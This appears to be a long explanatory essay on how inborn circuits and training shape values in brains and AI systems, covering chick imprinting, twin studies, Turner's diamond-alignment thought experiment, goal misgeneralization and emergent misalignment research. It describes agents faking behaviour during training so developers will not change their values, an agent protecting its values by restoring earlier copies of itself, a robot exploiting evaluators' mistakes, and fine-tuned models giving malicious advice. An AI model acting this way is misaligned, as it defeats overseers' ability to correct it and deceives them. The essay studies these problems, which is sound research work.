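A predictor, like a reward, can become linked to the wrong thought, such as a daydream you were having when the spider appeared. Byrnes proposes that the detector first draws your attention to the spider, and that the predictor learns only while you are attending to what you see. He also uses attention to explain empathy. When the signal for another person comes on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily sensations, so the steering part can treat any feeling in the cortex as the other person's. He derives compassion and a drive to feel liked from this mechanism. He is very confident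 about the detectors and predictors, but considers the specific social drives speculative.

If Byrnes is right, a genetically specified circuit comes to respond to thoughts about people, although it can't at birth. Whether this means genes have access to the concept depends partly on how "access" is defined. The more important disagreement is about how much inborn circuits can teach. A reward indicates only how good an outcome was, while separate signals for fear, disgust and the presence of a person can attach a different reaction to each concept.

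Others in the discussion of Turner's essay argued that learned concepts are tied to inborn circuits from the start. Animals had circuits for responding to hunger and danger long before the cortex evolved, and the cortex learns partly by predicting the bodily signals those circuits produce. Its concept of an armed stranger would therefore be connected to a racing heart as soon as it formed. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that such connections extend to abstract concepts.

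### What a chick learns to follow

Imprinting is a good test case because researchers can control everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches. A newly hatched chick follows a conspicuous moving object, normally its mother, learns what the object looks like, and stays close to it from then on. A chick can also become attached to a person or a box.

In 1985 Mark Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and Gabriel Horn showed dark-reared chicks either a rotating red box or a rotating stuffed jungle fowl hen, then let them choose between the two. Chicks tested a day later preferred the hen more strongly than those tested after two hours, whichever object they had seen. Chicks that had seen neither object also came to prefer the hen.

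Johnson and Horn then tested what attracted chicks that had never seen a hen. The chicks preferred an intact stuffed hen to one with its parts jumbled, but not to one with a jumbled body and an intact head and neck. A stuffed duck or polecat attracted them about as much as the hen did. Horn and his colleagues also showed that learning depends on a different part of the brain from this rough preference. After damage to one region of the forebrain, chicks had trouble recognizing the particular object they had been trained on, but hens in general still attracted them.

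In 2005, Giorgio Vallortigara and his colleagues found an equally rough preference for movement. They showed newly hatched chicks a few points of light that moved like parts of a walking hen. The chicks preferred these to points that didn't move like an animal, but they approached points that moved like a cat just as readily.

Justin Wood studied what chicks learn about the object they follow. In an experiment published in 2013, he raised chicks in chambers where the only object they saw was a virtual one that turned through a narrow range of angles on a screen. In their second week, the chicks had to choose between this object and an unfamiliar one. They generally recognized the first object from angles they had never seen. In a later experiment, chicks raised with smoothly moving objects learned to recognize shapes and colours, while chicks whose objects moved in jumps were severely impaired.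 We would expect this result if chicks learn about objects by linking each view to the next, as a predictive learner does.

The chicks therefore start with a rough detector and become attached to a much more specific learned concept. An image on a screen can't feed or warm a chick, so the attachment doesn't require food or warmth. One participant in the discussion of *human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* thinks human values in general form in a similar way, through a process he or she calls "proxy matching", in which an inborn circuit responds to something that usually accompanies the target and the learned concept gradually takes over. Turner replied that a chick can see a hen's shape and movement directly, so imprinting doesn't show that genes can reach a concept like "cheating".

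Imprinting fits both theories. The detector might reward the chick for staying close to the object, as Turner would expect, or train a predictor, as Byrnes would. Either way, something has to limit later learning, because every other hen sets off the detector and the chick would otherwise become attached to all of them. Chicks that spend days with a second object can come to prefer it, but Bolhuis and Patrick Bateson found in 1990 that the first object keeps an advantage. That advantage resembles the "job security" in Turner and Pope's argument.

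A 2024 study by Wood, Spelke and colleagues is harder to reconcile with learning from scratch. They raised chicks in a virtual world where objects jumped to a different place whenever they were hidden, yet the chicks still searched as if hidden objects stayed where they were. Evidently chicks hatch with more than a preference for heads. But chicks can walk within hours, and their brains are much more mature at hatching than human brains are at birth, so human infants may have to learn more.

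### What attracts newborn babies

Human newborns have a similar preference. In 1975 Carolyn Goren and her colleagues moved head-shaped boards in front of 40 babies who were typically nine minutes old. The babies turned further to follow a drawing of a face than one with the same features scrambled. Johnson and others got a similar result in 1991 and found that this tendency declines in the second month. Johnson and John Morton proposed that babies have two systems, an inborn one that directs them towards faces and one that learns from what they then see.

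Viola Macchi Cassia, Chiara Turati and Francesca Simion reported in 2004 that newborns prefer top-heavy patterns, those with more features in the upper half, and that this more general preference could explain why they look at faces. Such a preference might be enough for Byrnes's theory, because most of the top-heavy patterns that come close to a baby are faces. Chicks seem more selective. In experiments that Vallortigara's group published in 2010, chicks preferred face-like patterns even when the alternative was equally top-heavy.

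The evidence from monkeys is mixed. Yoichi Sugita reported in 2008 that monkeys raised without seeing faces still preferred to look at them, but Arcaro's monkeys looked mostly at hands. A preference for looking at faces would only help a baby learn about people, and other signals would have to make her care about them.

### The objection from heritability

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks Turner and Pope attribute too little to genes. He points out that natural selection preserves gene variants that work, so genes never have to locate a concept in the brain. If genes had to locate whatever they influence, they couldn't build a heart or a spine either.

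The heart isn't quite a fair comparison, because it forms in the same place in every embryo, so genes can control its growth there. But Miller is right that evolution requires no understanding of why a circuit works. A crude detector that happened to make parents look after their babies would spread.

His main evidence comes from studies of twins. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that genetic differences account for. A simple estimate compares how similar identical and fraternal twins are:

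h² = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal)

If scores on a political questionnaire had a correlation of 0.6 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins, heritability would be 40 per cent. Miller cites a heritability of about 40 per cent for political values. He also cites a 2015 analysis of more than 14 million pairs of twins and 17,804 traits, which found an average heritability of 49 per cent. Growing up in the same family usually made little difference.

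These figures are strong evidence against a theory in which everyone starts with the same rewards and learning rules, and only experience makes people's values differ. They don't show how genes affect values. Turner points out that mathematical ability is heritable too, although our ancestors had little use for mathematics, and suggests that genes alter general settings of the learning process. Similarly, a gene that made people more anxious could change how they vote even if the brain had no inborn circuit for politics. Heritability can also be close to zero for a trait that genes control tightly, such as having two hands, because people hardly differ in it. So caring about other people, which nearly everyone does, could have a large inborn component that twin studies would miss.

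One reply under Miller's *The Heritability of Human Values: A Behavior Genetic Critique* estimates that describing our inborn reward circuits would take perhaps thousands of lines of simplified computer code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. If so, most of the detail in adult wants must be learned, but a few thousand lines would still leave room for many detectors like the ones Byrnes proposes.

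A more direct test would be to look for a gene that affects only how people think about one thing, such as power. Miller's evidence suggests such genes will be hard to find, since most traits depend on many genes with small effects, and each gene affects many traits.

### Values learned through language

Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, thinks the debate overestimates the role of inborn drives. In his view, most human values are concepts that people absorb from their culture, mainly through language. Inborn rewards strongly shape behaviour when someone is hungry or in danger. Once those needs are met, people mostly do what they have learned a person like them should do.

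Millidge also explains how a value could spread from one concept to another without new rewards. Suppose the brain represents each concept as a vector, x, and estimates its value as V(x) = w·x. If rewards have taught it to like only concept A, w points in the direction of A. If all concept vectors have the same length, the value of any other concept is then proportional to the cosine of the angle between its vector and A's. If a political campaign keeps mentioning B together with A and raises this cosine from 0.2 to 0.6, B becomes three times as attractive, even though B itself has brought no reward.

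This could explain why people who share a culture agree about honour or fairness, for which no simple detector seems possible. The genome would also need to specify less, because it would only have to make children responsive to the people around them. But this doesn't explain why children are responsive. Millidge says praise and blame help attach value to cultural concepts, which only works if a child cares about praise. Byrnes proposes a drive to feel liked, which would explain why children care. Attachment can also develop without language, as it does in chicks.

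### The ungrounded alignment problem

In *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (2025), Pickett, Nain and colleagues turned the puzzle into a task for a neural network. They wanted to build into the network a response to a particular idea before knowing how its senses would represent that idea. Their test idea was "fnord", a made-up word that characters in a series of novels fear.

The network received English text as a series of unlabeled pictures, one for each letter. In one version the pictures were handwritten letters. In another they were photographs, with apples standing for "a", beds for "f" and buses for "n". The researchers also rearranged the pixels, so the network couldn't rely on what images normally look like.

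Its only inborn knowledge was a table of how often each letter follows each other letter in English. For example, "h" follows "t" about 14 per cent of the time. If the network gives the current picture a probability e(x) of being letter x, the table predicts the next letter y with probability

d(y) = Σₓ P(y | x) e(x)

Training adjusted the network so that its reading of each picture matched the table's prediction better than its readings of other pictures did. A built-in detector then looked for the sequence f, n, o, r, d. The table compares this method with one that relied only on how common each letter is:

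| Inborn knowledge | "Fnord", handwriting | "Fnord", photographs | Single handwritten letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which letters follow which | 99.9% | 85.5% | 82.1% |
| How common each letter is | 64.1% | 56.1% | 4.5% |
| None (guessing) | 50% | 50% | 3.8% |

A network of the same design trained with labels recognized 82.3 per cent of the handwritten letters, hardly more than the one trained without them. Letter frequencies alone aren't enough to tell all the letters apart, because some, such as "l" and "h", are almost equally common. Letter pairs distinguish these two, since "h" follows "t" much more often than "l" does.

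So relations between concepts can be enough to identify them, even when nobody knows in advance what they will look like. The network has one output for each letter in the table, and training forces each output to stand for its letter, so each concept forms at an output the designers chose. This is different from searching a finished world model for a concept, which Turner thinks genes can't do. But genes might do something similar to this training by influencing how the cortex learns.

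The method as it stands would be hard for a brain to copy. Most training runs got stuck on a wrong assignment of pictures to letters, so Pickett and colleagues trained 64 networks each time and kept the one with the lowest loss. They couldn't make a single network succeed reliably, as a child's brain would have to. The table would also become far too large for everyday concepts. For a vocabulary of 30,000 words, it would have 900 million entries, which at one byte each is more information than the human genome can hold. Pickett and colleagues suggest replacing the table with a predictive model and attaching a reward to the detector, but they haven't yet tested whether a network would learn to value what the detector finds.

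## A thought experiment: training an agent to value diamonds

Turner wrote *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* to show how developers might give an AI a value they choose by rewarding it for using a concept it already has. The AI in his story should make lots of diamonds. Choosing diamonds lets him set aside the question of what people really want, and he counts the training as a success even if the AI kills everyone. Nobody has run the experiment. Turner made up many of the details, and he thought advanced AI was more likely to come from language modelling than from the training he describes.

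### From a concept to a reflex

The agent first learns by predicting a very large dataset that includes several kinds of data. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people in simulations. Both datasets contain more about diamonds than usual, and some people in the simulations walk towards diamonds because they want them. Turner expects the agent to form a diamond concept like ours.

The developers then train the agent with a policy-gradient algorithm, rewarding it for approaching diamonds. Turner thinks the algorithm can most easily add a rule like "if there is a diamond, move towards it", because the network already represents diamonds and can move towards things.

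Turner refers to a quantity called the neural tangent kernel, which makes "easiest" more precise. Let f(x) be the agent's inclination to approach in situation x, so that it approaches with probability p = σ(f(x)). If it approaches in another situation, x′, and receives a reward r, its inclination in x changes by about

Δf(x) ≈ η r (1 − p) K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here p is the probability of approaching in x′, and the gradients are with respect to the network's parameters. When the concepts stay fixed, K is the sum of φᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′) over all concepts, so the effect of a reward in one situation carries over to others where the same concepts are active.

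A reward for approaching a diamond therefore also makes the agent more likely to approach other gems. If "diamond" and "gem" both have an activity of 1, both weights start at zero, and η is 1, then one rewarded approach to a diamond raises each weight to 0.5. The agent would then approach another diamond 73 per cent of the time and a sapphire 62 per cent.

Turner's developers therefore include contrast cases, in which they penalize the agent for approaching a sapphire, five chairs, a shiny white object or a small object that isn't a diamond. If the same batch of training includes one penalized approach to a sapphire, "gem" loses the 0.5 it gained and "diamond" keeps its 0.5. The agent now approaches diamonds 62 per cent of the time and sapphires 50 per cent, and further batches widen the gap. The developers could also examine the network's activity and choose cases that only the diamond feature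 separates correctly. Charles Foster, who gave Turner feedback on the essay, suggested putting a label reading "diamond" under each diamond to activate the concept more strongly.

All this happens before the agent knows it is in training. An agent that knew could care about shiny objects but approach only diamonds, so that the developers wouldn't change its values. Turner thinks an agent at this early stage can't do that, so the rewards act on its real inclinations.

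### From a reflex to a lasting value

Next, the developers give the agent harder tasks, such as mazes and simulated chess, and put a diamond at the end of each. The agent also picks up other values, for example from solving mazes. But diamonds are present every time it receives a reward, so Turner expects the diamond value to grow strongest.

The developers also offer the agent gambles. They penalize it for taking two diamonds for certain and reward it for taking a 50 per cent chance of five. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so the agent learns to prefer more diamonds even at some risk.

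As predictive training continues, the agent forms more advanced concepts. Turner expects the diamond concept to keep its role because the agent already uses it to earn rewards, so a newer concept would add little reward. One commenter on the essay suspected that this might not be enough, and that only the agent's own wish to keep its diamond concept would stop stranger, more effective concepts from replacing it. Turner agreed that this was possible.

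Late in the story, the agent understands its own training and predicts that there would be fewer diamonds if it stopped caring about them. It therefore protects this value, and might restore an earlier copy of itself if it notices the value weakening. It also settles conflicts among its values. An agent that likes both looking at diamonds and acquiring them might admire a nearby one and miss a brief chance to get a hundred elsewhere. It could satisfy both values by acquiring the hundred first and looking at the nearby one afterwards. Turner calls such a settlement a "values handshake".

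Turner lists several of these steps as open problems:

| Step | Premise it relies on | What Turner leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction supplies a diamond concept | Different learners form much the same concepts | How to make sure that the concept forms |
| Rewards attach to that concept | Concepts form in a predictable order, and reward acts on those in use | How to make sure that the value forms |
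| The value persists through harder tasks | A concept that carries value tends to keep it | How to make the value general enough that other values don't remove it |
| The value survives self-understanding | The same premise, extended to an agent that can change itself | How to keep new ideas about itself from changing what it values |

He also leaves open whether shard theory is broadly right. He considers the first two steps the easiest to check, because researchers could study them in existing kinds of model. The January 2023 essay *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* is less optimistic. It says plans like this one require "magic", meaning steps that nobody yet knows how to carry out.

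The second step works only if the agent forms the diamond concept before any concept of the training process. As evidence that different learners form concepts in a similar order, Turner cites a study in which neural networks with different designs learned to classify the same examples in a similar order. But this agreement disappeared on some artificial datasets constructed for the study, and the order in which a network gets examples right isn't the order in which it forms concepts. Turner also notes that crows reach developmental milestones in roughly the same order as human babies. Neither observation is direct evidence about whether an agent would form the concept of a diamond before the concept of being watched by its trainers.

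### When the trainers make mistakes

One commenter considers the plan fatally flawed because the trainers will sometimes reward the wrong thing. The commenter expects the agent to learn what its trainers actually reward, including their mistakes. A concept of how the trainers assign rewards would match the rewards in every case, while "diamond" would match only when the trainers were right, so enough training should favor the first concept.

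Turner replied that the agent has a diamond concept when the rewards start but has never seen its trainers at work, so it has no concept of the labelling process that the first rewards could strengthen. He imagines only 50 to 1,000 trials at this stage. An occasional labelling mistake would slightly strengthen some irrelevant habit, such as turning round near a wall, and make the agent value diamonds somewhat less.

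Pope added that learners rarely work out the hidden source of their rewards. People didn't know they had reward circuits until they studied the brain, and even neuroscientists don't usually make activating those circuits their goal. He also pointed out that neural networks readily memorize exceptions to a simple rule without finding the more complicated process that produced them.

The commenter then argued, more modestly, that an agent can exploit a simple pattern in the labelling mistakes without understanding the whole labelling process. In one experiment with human feedback, a robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball so that it looked to the people judging it as if it was holding the ball. This shows that people can make the same mistake consistently enough for an agent to learn from it. It doesn't test Turner's story, though, because that agent had no pretrained concept of grasping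 for the rewards to strengthen.

With the simple policy-gradient rule, Turner's reply holds early in training, but the commenter's objection holds later. Suppose that the agent has two equally active concepts, "diamond" and "looks like a diamond". In every 100 trials, it meets 90 cut diamonds, which fit both concepts. It also meets 5 glass fakes, which the trainers mistake for diamonds, and 5 rough diamonds, which they don't recognize. They reward it for approaching cut diamonds and fakes, and penalize it for approaching rough diamonds. At first, "diamond" gains 85 units of weight for every 95 that "looks like a diamond" gains. Soon the agent approaches cut diamonds more than 99 per cent of the time, so rewarding it for doing so barely changes the weights. From then on, the trainers' mistakes have more influence than their correct labels, and the weight on "diamond" starts to fall. It returns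 to zero after about five times as much training as it took to reach its peak.

The developers could therefore limit the damage by stopping early, but Turner's story depends on rewards continuing for a long time. The order of learning helps if "looks like a diamond" doesn't exist yet or is only weakly active when training starts. This is doubtful for an agent trained on a vast amount of human data, since people often write about fakes and how gems look.

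The order of learning supports Turner's reply to the original objection more strongly, because a robot's particular trainers are harder to learn about in advance. Even so, an agent pretrained on text about machine learning could know in general terms that developers train AI systems with rewards. In Turner's story, the agent doesn't have a model of its own training until later.

### Whether early rewards leave a lasting mark

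Another commenter questions whether the order of training matters at all in very large networks. Each update then changes the network only slightly, so it stays in a region where the effect of one update hardly depends on the updates before it. The total change is close to a simple sum:

θ_final ≈ θ₀ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

Here each g is the gradient from one batch. A sum is the same in any order, so training on diamonds first would give diamonds no lasting advantage. The commenter also doubts that gradient descent builds mainly on a value that already works, because a single step strengthens everything in the network that would have helped.

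The objection has limits, as the commenter acknowledges. Developers usually train larger networks on more data, so the many small changes may still add up to a large one. Developers can also take larger steps. In reinforcement learning, the agent's early habits also affect what happens to it next, so a different start to training would lead to different batches.

The evidence on related effects is mixed. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that gradient starvation occurs even in extremely wide networks, but in that setting the strongest feature dominates, whether or not the network learned it first. Anguita and colleagues found that earlier training affects later learning only under some settings. The protection that Turner calls job security could therefore be strong in one network and nearly absent in another, and developers would have to find out which was true of theirs. If the order of learning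 has no effect, the fourth premise must depend on the strength of the diamond concept or on the agent's own efforts to preserve its values.

### Many nearby goals

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers originally posed the diamond problem, published a critique in October 2022. He doubts that an agent trained this way would care mainly about diamonds. He thinks it could easily come to value glittering things, stones cut in particular styles, or being near diamonds. The harder tasks would add further goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently, because the agent would be rewarded for learning to think well.

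Turner accepts that the agent would have many values, including power, games and human approval. He thinks these could exist alongside the diamond value without replacing it. He agrees that the wrong value could form and calls this one of the main ways the plan might fail, but he expects fairly simple changes to training to prevent it.

Early learning doesn't settle this disagreement. "Glittering" and "gem" are at least as simple as "diamond", and Saxe's theory suggests that a network may learn the broader concept first, so the agent probably has all three by the time it starts getting rewards. Turner has to rely on contrast cases to separate them, and these rule out only the alternatives that the developers think of or happen to include. For instance, a glass fake would separate "diamond" from "glittering", but it wouldn't separate "diamond" from "something people pay a lot for" if the agent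 knew that the glass was cheap.

Pope expects rewards to produce a large collection of slightly different diamond values. Human trainers tend to picture diamonds as jewellery, so the agent might prefer polished stones to a rough slab of pure diamond. Turner finds this variety reassuring. If an agent's final goals emerge from something like bargaining among its values, more values make it more likely that at least one matches what the developers wanted.

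The commenter who raised the labelling problem asked why having a variety of values should help. The values all come from the same rewards, so they may share the same errors. If they all favour things that look like diamonds, a convincing fake could satisfy them all. A group of similar values could also determine most decisions, so having many values doesn't guarantee that each affects the outcome. Turner's argument therefore works only if the values have different errors, and nothing in the order of learning makes that likely.

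### Wanting diamonds near or wanting more of them

An agent with a diamond concept still has to learn what to do about diamonds. The developers reward it for approaching them, but the same commenter points out that they never reward it for making new ones. It might never think of making any. It might even want all diamonds to be near it, and so dislike distant ones and oppose making more far away.

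The commenter compares concepts to words and values to sentences. "Approach diamonds" combines "diamond" with a concept of moving closer and some concept of the agent itself, while "produce diamonds" needs a different combination. Which value a reward creates depends on how easily the agent can form each combination from the concepts it has, so showing that it has the concept "diamond" isn't enough to predict which value it will learn.

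The commenter suggests rewarding the agent for increasing the amount of diamond in its surroundings. Turner agrees that developers could add this to the training, but he expects an agent that wants to acquire diamonds to think of making them even without this reward, since people often want things they have never been rewarded for. For example, he would like humanity to build Dyson swarms (vast collections of satellites that capture a star's energy), although he has never received a reward for building one.

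This reply works better if the agent wants to own diamonds than if it only wants to stand beside one. An agent that wants to own more diamonds has a reason to make them, while an agent that wants to stand beside a diamond needs only one. The gambles with two or five diamonds may push the agent towards wanting more, although the commenter thinks their effect depends on exactly how the agent receives them. The problem would remain even if "diamond" were the first concept the agent learned. Learning the concept of "producing" early might help, but only if the rewards also gave the agent a reason to use it.

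### What reflection might change

Soares's other main objection concerns the agent once it begins to examine its own values. He points out that people's concern for others depends on the situation. Someone who couldn't bring himself to kill a hundred thousand people one after another might still be able to drop a nuclear bomb on them. If he noticed the inconsistency, he might decide to care more about distant people or less about nearby ones. Soares doesn't think we can predict which he would choose by comparing the strength of his feelings. For example, a person can greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet stop after thinking it over.

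Turner thinks the strength of a value is still some evidence that it will last. In Soares's example, the enjoyment conflicts directly with other things the person cares about, such as being kind. The agent's diamond value would conflict with its other values mainly over resources, which it could divide among them. If most of its decisions already depended on how many diamonds would result, it would also reject any new set of goals that would result in fewer.

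That argument assumes that the diamond value is dominant when the agent begins to reflect. A participant in the discussion of Soares's critique suggests that other values may have an advantage, because the agent would use its planning abilities to reflect, and a value like seeking power or doing science might be more closely tied to those abilities than a habit of approaching diamonds. The habit could then resemble an urge to eat ice cream whenever you see it, which you plan around and don't consider one of your values. Another participant proposes training the agent during reflection too, by rewarding it when it concludes that it wants more diamonds. Developers would then have to distinguish sincere conclusions from ones the agent gives to get the reward.

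Turner argues that a reflective agent wouldn't want to fool itself. He imagines an agent whose diamond concept, by accident, responds very strongly to bacteria that grow in diamond shapes on the third Tuesday of the year. The agent could trigger the concept by growing these bacteria, but Turner argues that it would reject the plan. Similarly, someone who likes spending time with friends doesn't look for a daydream that would convince him he was with them, because he judges that plan by its real consequences, which don't include seeing his friends. One commenter asked how thinking hard about many plans differs from searching for one that exploits a flaw in your own judgement. Turner was confident that they differ, and took up the question in later essays.

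Learning about diamonds early doesn't resolve any of these worries about reflection. It may help the diamond value grow strong, but the dispute is about whether a value's strength determines whether it survives. Early learning could even cause trouble for some values. Turner gives the example of an agent that at first thinks of itself as a robot and later finds out that it runs on many computers in a server farm. If it learned to value being near diamonds when "near" meant close to the robot's body, it now has to work out what being near a diamond means.

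## Experiments on which concept training selects

Turner's developers need contrast cases because many concepts fit the same rewards. Researchers can find out which concept training selects by training a network on examples where two concepts give the same answer, then testing it on examples where the answers differ. Training might select a concept because it is more available or simpler.

### Colour, shape and texture

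*What shapes feature representations?* trained image networks on pictures of ten shapes in ten colours and ten textures. In one task, shape and colour always went together, so every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, and a network could name the class from either feature. Before training, probes detected colour best, then shape, then texture. After training, probes still detected colour almost perfectly, but they detected shape less well. In some layers they detected shape less well than before training, although shape predicted the class just as well as colour. When shape and texture went together instead, the networks favoured shape. The order was the same in two different image networks.

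These probes measured what the networks represented. A second experiment tested which feature determined a network's answers, using lists of 32 zeros and ones. A single layer could compute the easy feature, while the hard one needed a combination of entries, like the rule about berries that are either red or round but not both. The hard feature matched the correct label 90 per cent of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature once that matched 80 per cent of the time, even though this made its answers less accurate. The network had only 256 training examples, and the hard feature might do better with more.

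A bias toward simplicity and the easy feature's availability explain the result equally well, because a probe could also detect that feature better in the untrained network.

Separately trained networks also developed more similar representations when they learned easier features. The correlation between two networks' patterns of similarity was 0.62 when both had learned to classify shapes and 0.41 when both had learned textures. But two untrained networks also had a correlation of 0.62, so much of the similarity between the shape-trained networks may come from their design.

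### Strength against reliability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, found a way to vary strength without varying simplicity. Their artificial data had a core feature, z_c, and a shortcut feature, z_s, which was less reliable or at best equally reliable. They combined the two into one input:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Each w is a random direction and each α sets a feature's strength. Both features are equally simple because each is a single direction in the input. The researchers then measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the best possible classifier would.

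The core feature indicated the right class 90 per cent of the time. When the shortcut was just as reliable, networks used the stronger feature more. They also relied too much on a shortcut that was right only 85 per cent of the time but was 64 times as strong. Deeper networks had a larger bias toward the stronger feature. Linear networks had little, because a linear classifier can give a weak feature a larger weight, and its best solution doesn't depend on how strong the features are.

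Hermann and colleagues derived a rule for the trade-off between a feature's strength and its reliability in a very wide network with one nonlinear hidden layer. The network relies more on the feature with the larger αμ, where α is the feature's strength and μ is the distance from the class average to the boundary between classes, in standard deviations. Reliabilities of 90 and 85 per cent correspond to a μ of 1.28 and 1.04, so the network relies more on the less reliable feature once it is about 1.24 times as strong as the other. A feature that is right only 60 per cent of the time would have to be about five times as strong as the 90 per cent feature. The derivation uses several approximations, and it predicts which feature the network relies on more, but not how much more.

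The same thing happened with pictures. When the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the class, an image network relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was the less reliable indicator. In photos of birds pasted onto land or water, the network relied on the background more than the background's reliability justified. It recognized birds on the wrong background more often when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background, or removed the background's colour.

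These experiments support the idea that availability has an effect separate from simplicity. In further tests, hiding the core feature behind extra nonlinear steps also increased the bias, so simplicity matters too. The bird photos suggest that objects are at a disadvantage because they usually fill less of a picture than the background does.

Whether a concept is easy to select therefore depends on the concepts it competes with. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) similarly argues that a definition of a shortcut has to compare two features, and notes that researchers still haven't agreed on a definition.

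### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of test with rewards in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

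When the researchers then moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. The coin still had some influence, since the agent reached it more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have by chance.

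The researchers made the wall permeable to check whether the agent was heading for it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through every time. But the training method, PPO, also trains a critic, which estimates future reward as V does in the value equation. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to it. The same rewards had therefore produced two different proxies for the coin, one in the agent's choices and another in its predictions of reward. Neither availability nor simplicity explains this unless the critic and the part that chooses actions also differ in some other way.

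"Go right" has both advantages over "go to the coin". It is simpler, because the agent doesn't have to recognize anything, and it applies at every step. If the coin is on screen for only the last 20 of 100 steps, five times as many updates can strengthen "go right". Once "go right" reliably gets the agent to the end, little error remains to strengthen "go to the coin".

Frequency may also explain an agent's behavior in a game with keys and chests. The agent received rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It had learned to pursue keys, and the researchers suggest that this was easier to learn because collecting keys happened more often than receiving rewards.

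### Cheese in the corner

In another experiment, an agent learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region in that corner. Position continued to affect behaviour until the region was quite large.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The agent's training mazes had the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares. They tested it in 5,239 mazes where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner split at some point, and it reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them.

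Three distances in the maze predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the agent would go for the cheese. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was closer in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the length of the path. Turner and Pope would expect this dependence on context from a shard.

Mini and colleagues also found that, in a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese's location. Each channel is a grid of numbers covering the maze. When the researchers replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value could send the agent to a chosen part of the maze, though not to every part.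 The network had therefore learned to use both the object and the position.

### Whether objects are easy to value

The agents in CoinRun and the cheese experiments had no predictive training before they were rewarded. They had to learn to recognize a coin or a piece of cheese from the rewards alone, so at the start they had no such concept for a reward to strengthen. The results therefore count against the claim that any learner finds objects easy to value, but not against the weaker claim that objects are natural things to value.

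A better test of Turner and Pope's account would be to train a network to predict video of CoinRun, confirm with a probe that it represents the coin, and only then reward it for reaching the coin. Even then, the network might learn to go right rather than to pursue the coin. A network that predicts the game well would probably also represent how far the agent has got through the level, and "go right" would still apply at every step.

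A few contrast cases changed the outcome. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original result, then found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20 per cent of each level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere. Children encounter such variation without anyone planning it, because juice turns up in the fridge, on the table and in a bag. Nine-month-olds who keep reaching for a toy in its old hiding place may be relying on position too, although limited memory could also explain their error.

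Even when training rules out position as the goal, it leaves open which property of an object the learner will pursue. In another maze experiment, an agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, preferring the right colour to the right shape. Probes of untrained image networks found the same order, which supports the availability explanation. Similarly, a child who always gets juice from a green pouch might start out wanting green pouches.

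### From insecure code to robbing a bank

Language models have a long period of predictive training before anyone rewards them. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model could fit these data by learning to write insecure code, or by becoming harmful more generally. After this training, it sometimes gave openly malicious answers to unrelated questions, and did so about a fifth of the time on eight selected questions. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

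In one comparison, the insecure code stayed the same but users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, and the effect disappeared. The model had therefore generalized from something about giving insecure code to a person who hadn't asked for it, rather than from the code itself.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) repeated the experiment with incorrect answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on any of the eight produced broad misalignment. A model trained on bad car advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. A version of GPT-4o without safety training behaved much the same way, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing that training.

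Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in text before answering, by reinforcement learning. A grader rewarded it for incorrect answers, and it too became broadly misaligned in several subjects. A grade contains far less information than a complete example answer, so they infer that the broad disposition is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Turner and Pope's account would predict something close to this. Cruz and colleagues chose both competing features in advance when they rewarded GPT-2 for its film reviews, whereas the broad feature in the o3-mini experiment came from the model.

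### A persona from pretraining

To find out what the training had strengthened, the OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on GPT-4o's activity while processing pretraining text. They took the 1,000 features whose activity increased most after training on incorrect answers, added each one's direction to the original model's activity, and picked the ten that affected misalignment most. Adding these directions made the original model give harmful answers, and subtracting them made the misaligned models give fewer.

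The strongest of the ten responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it "toxic persona". Several others respond to sarcasm or to satirical bad advice. The researchers' explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. The new training rewards incorrect answers, and strengthening a harmful character makes those answers more likely, along with the character's other behaviour.

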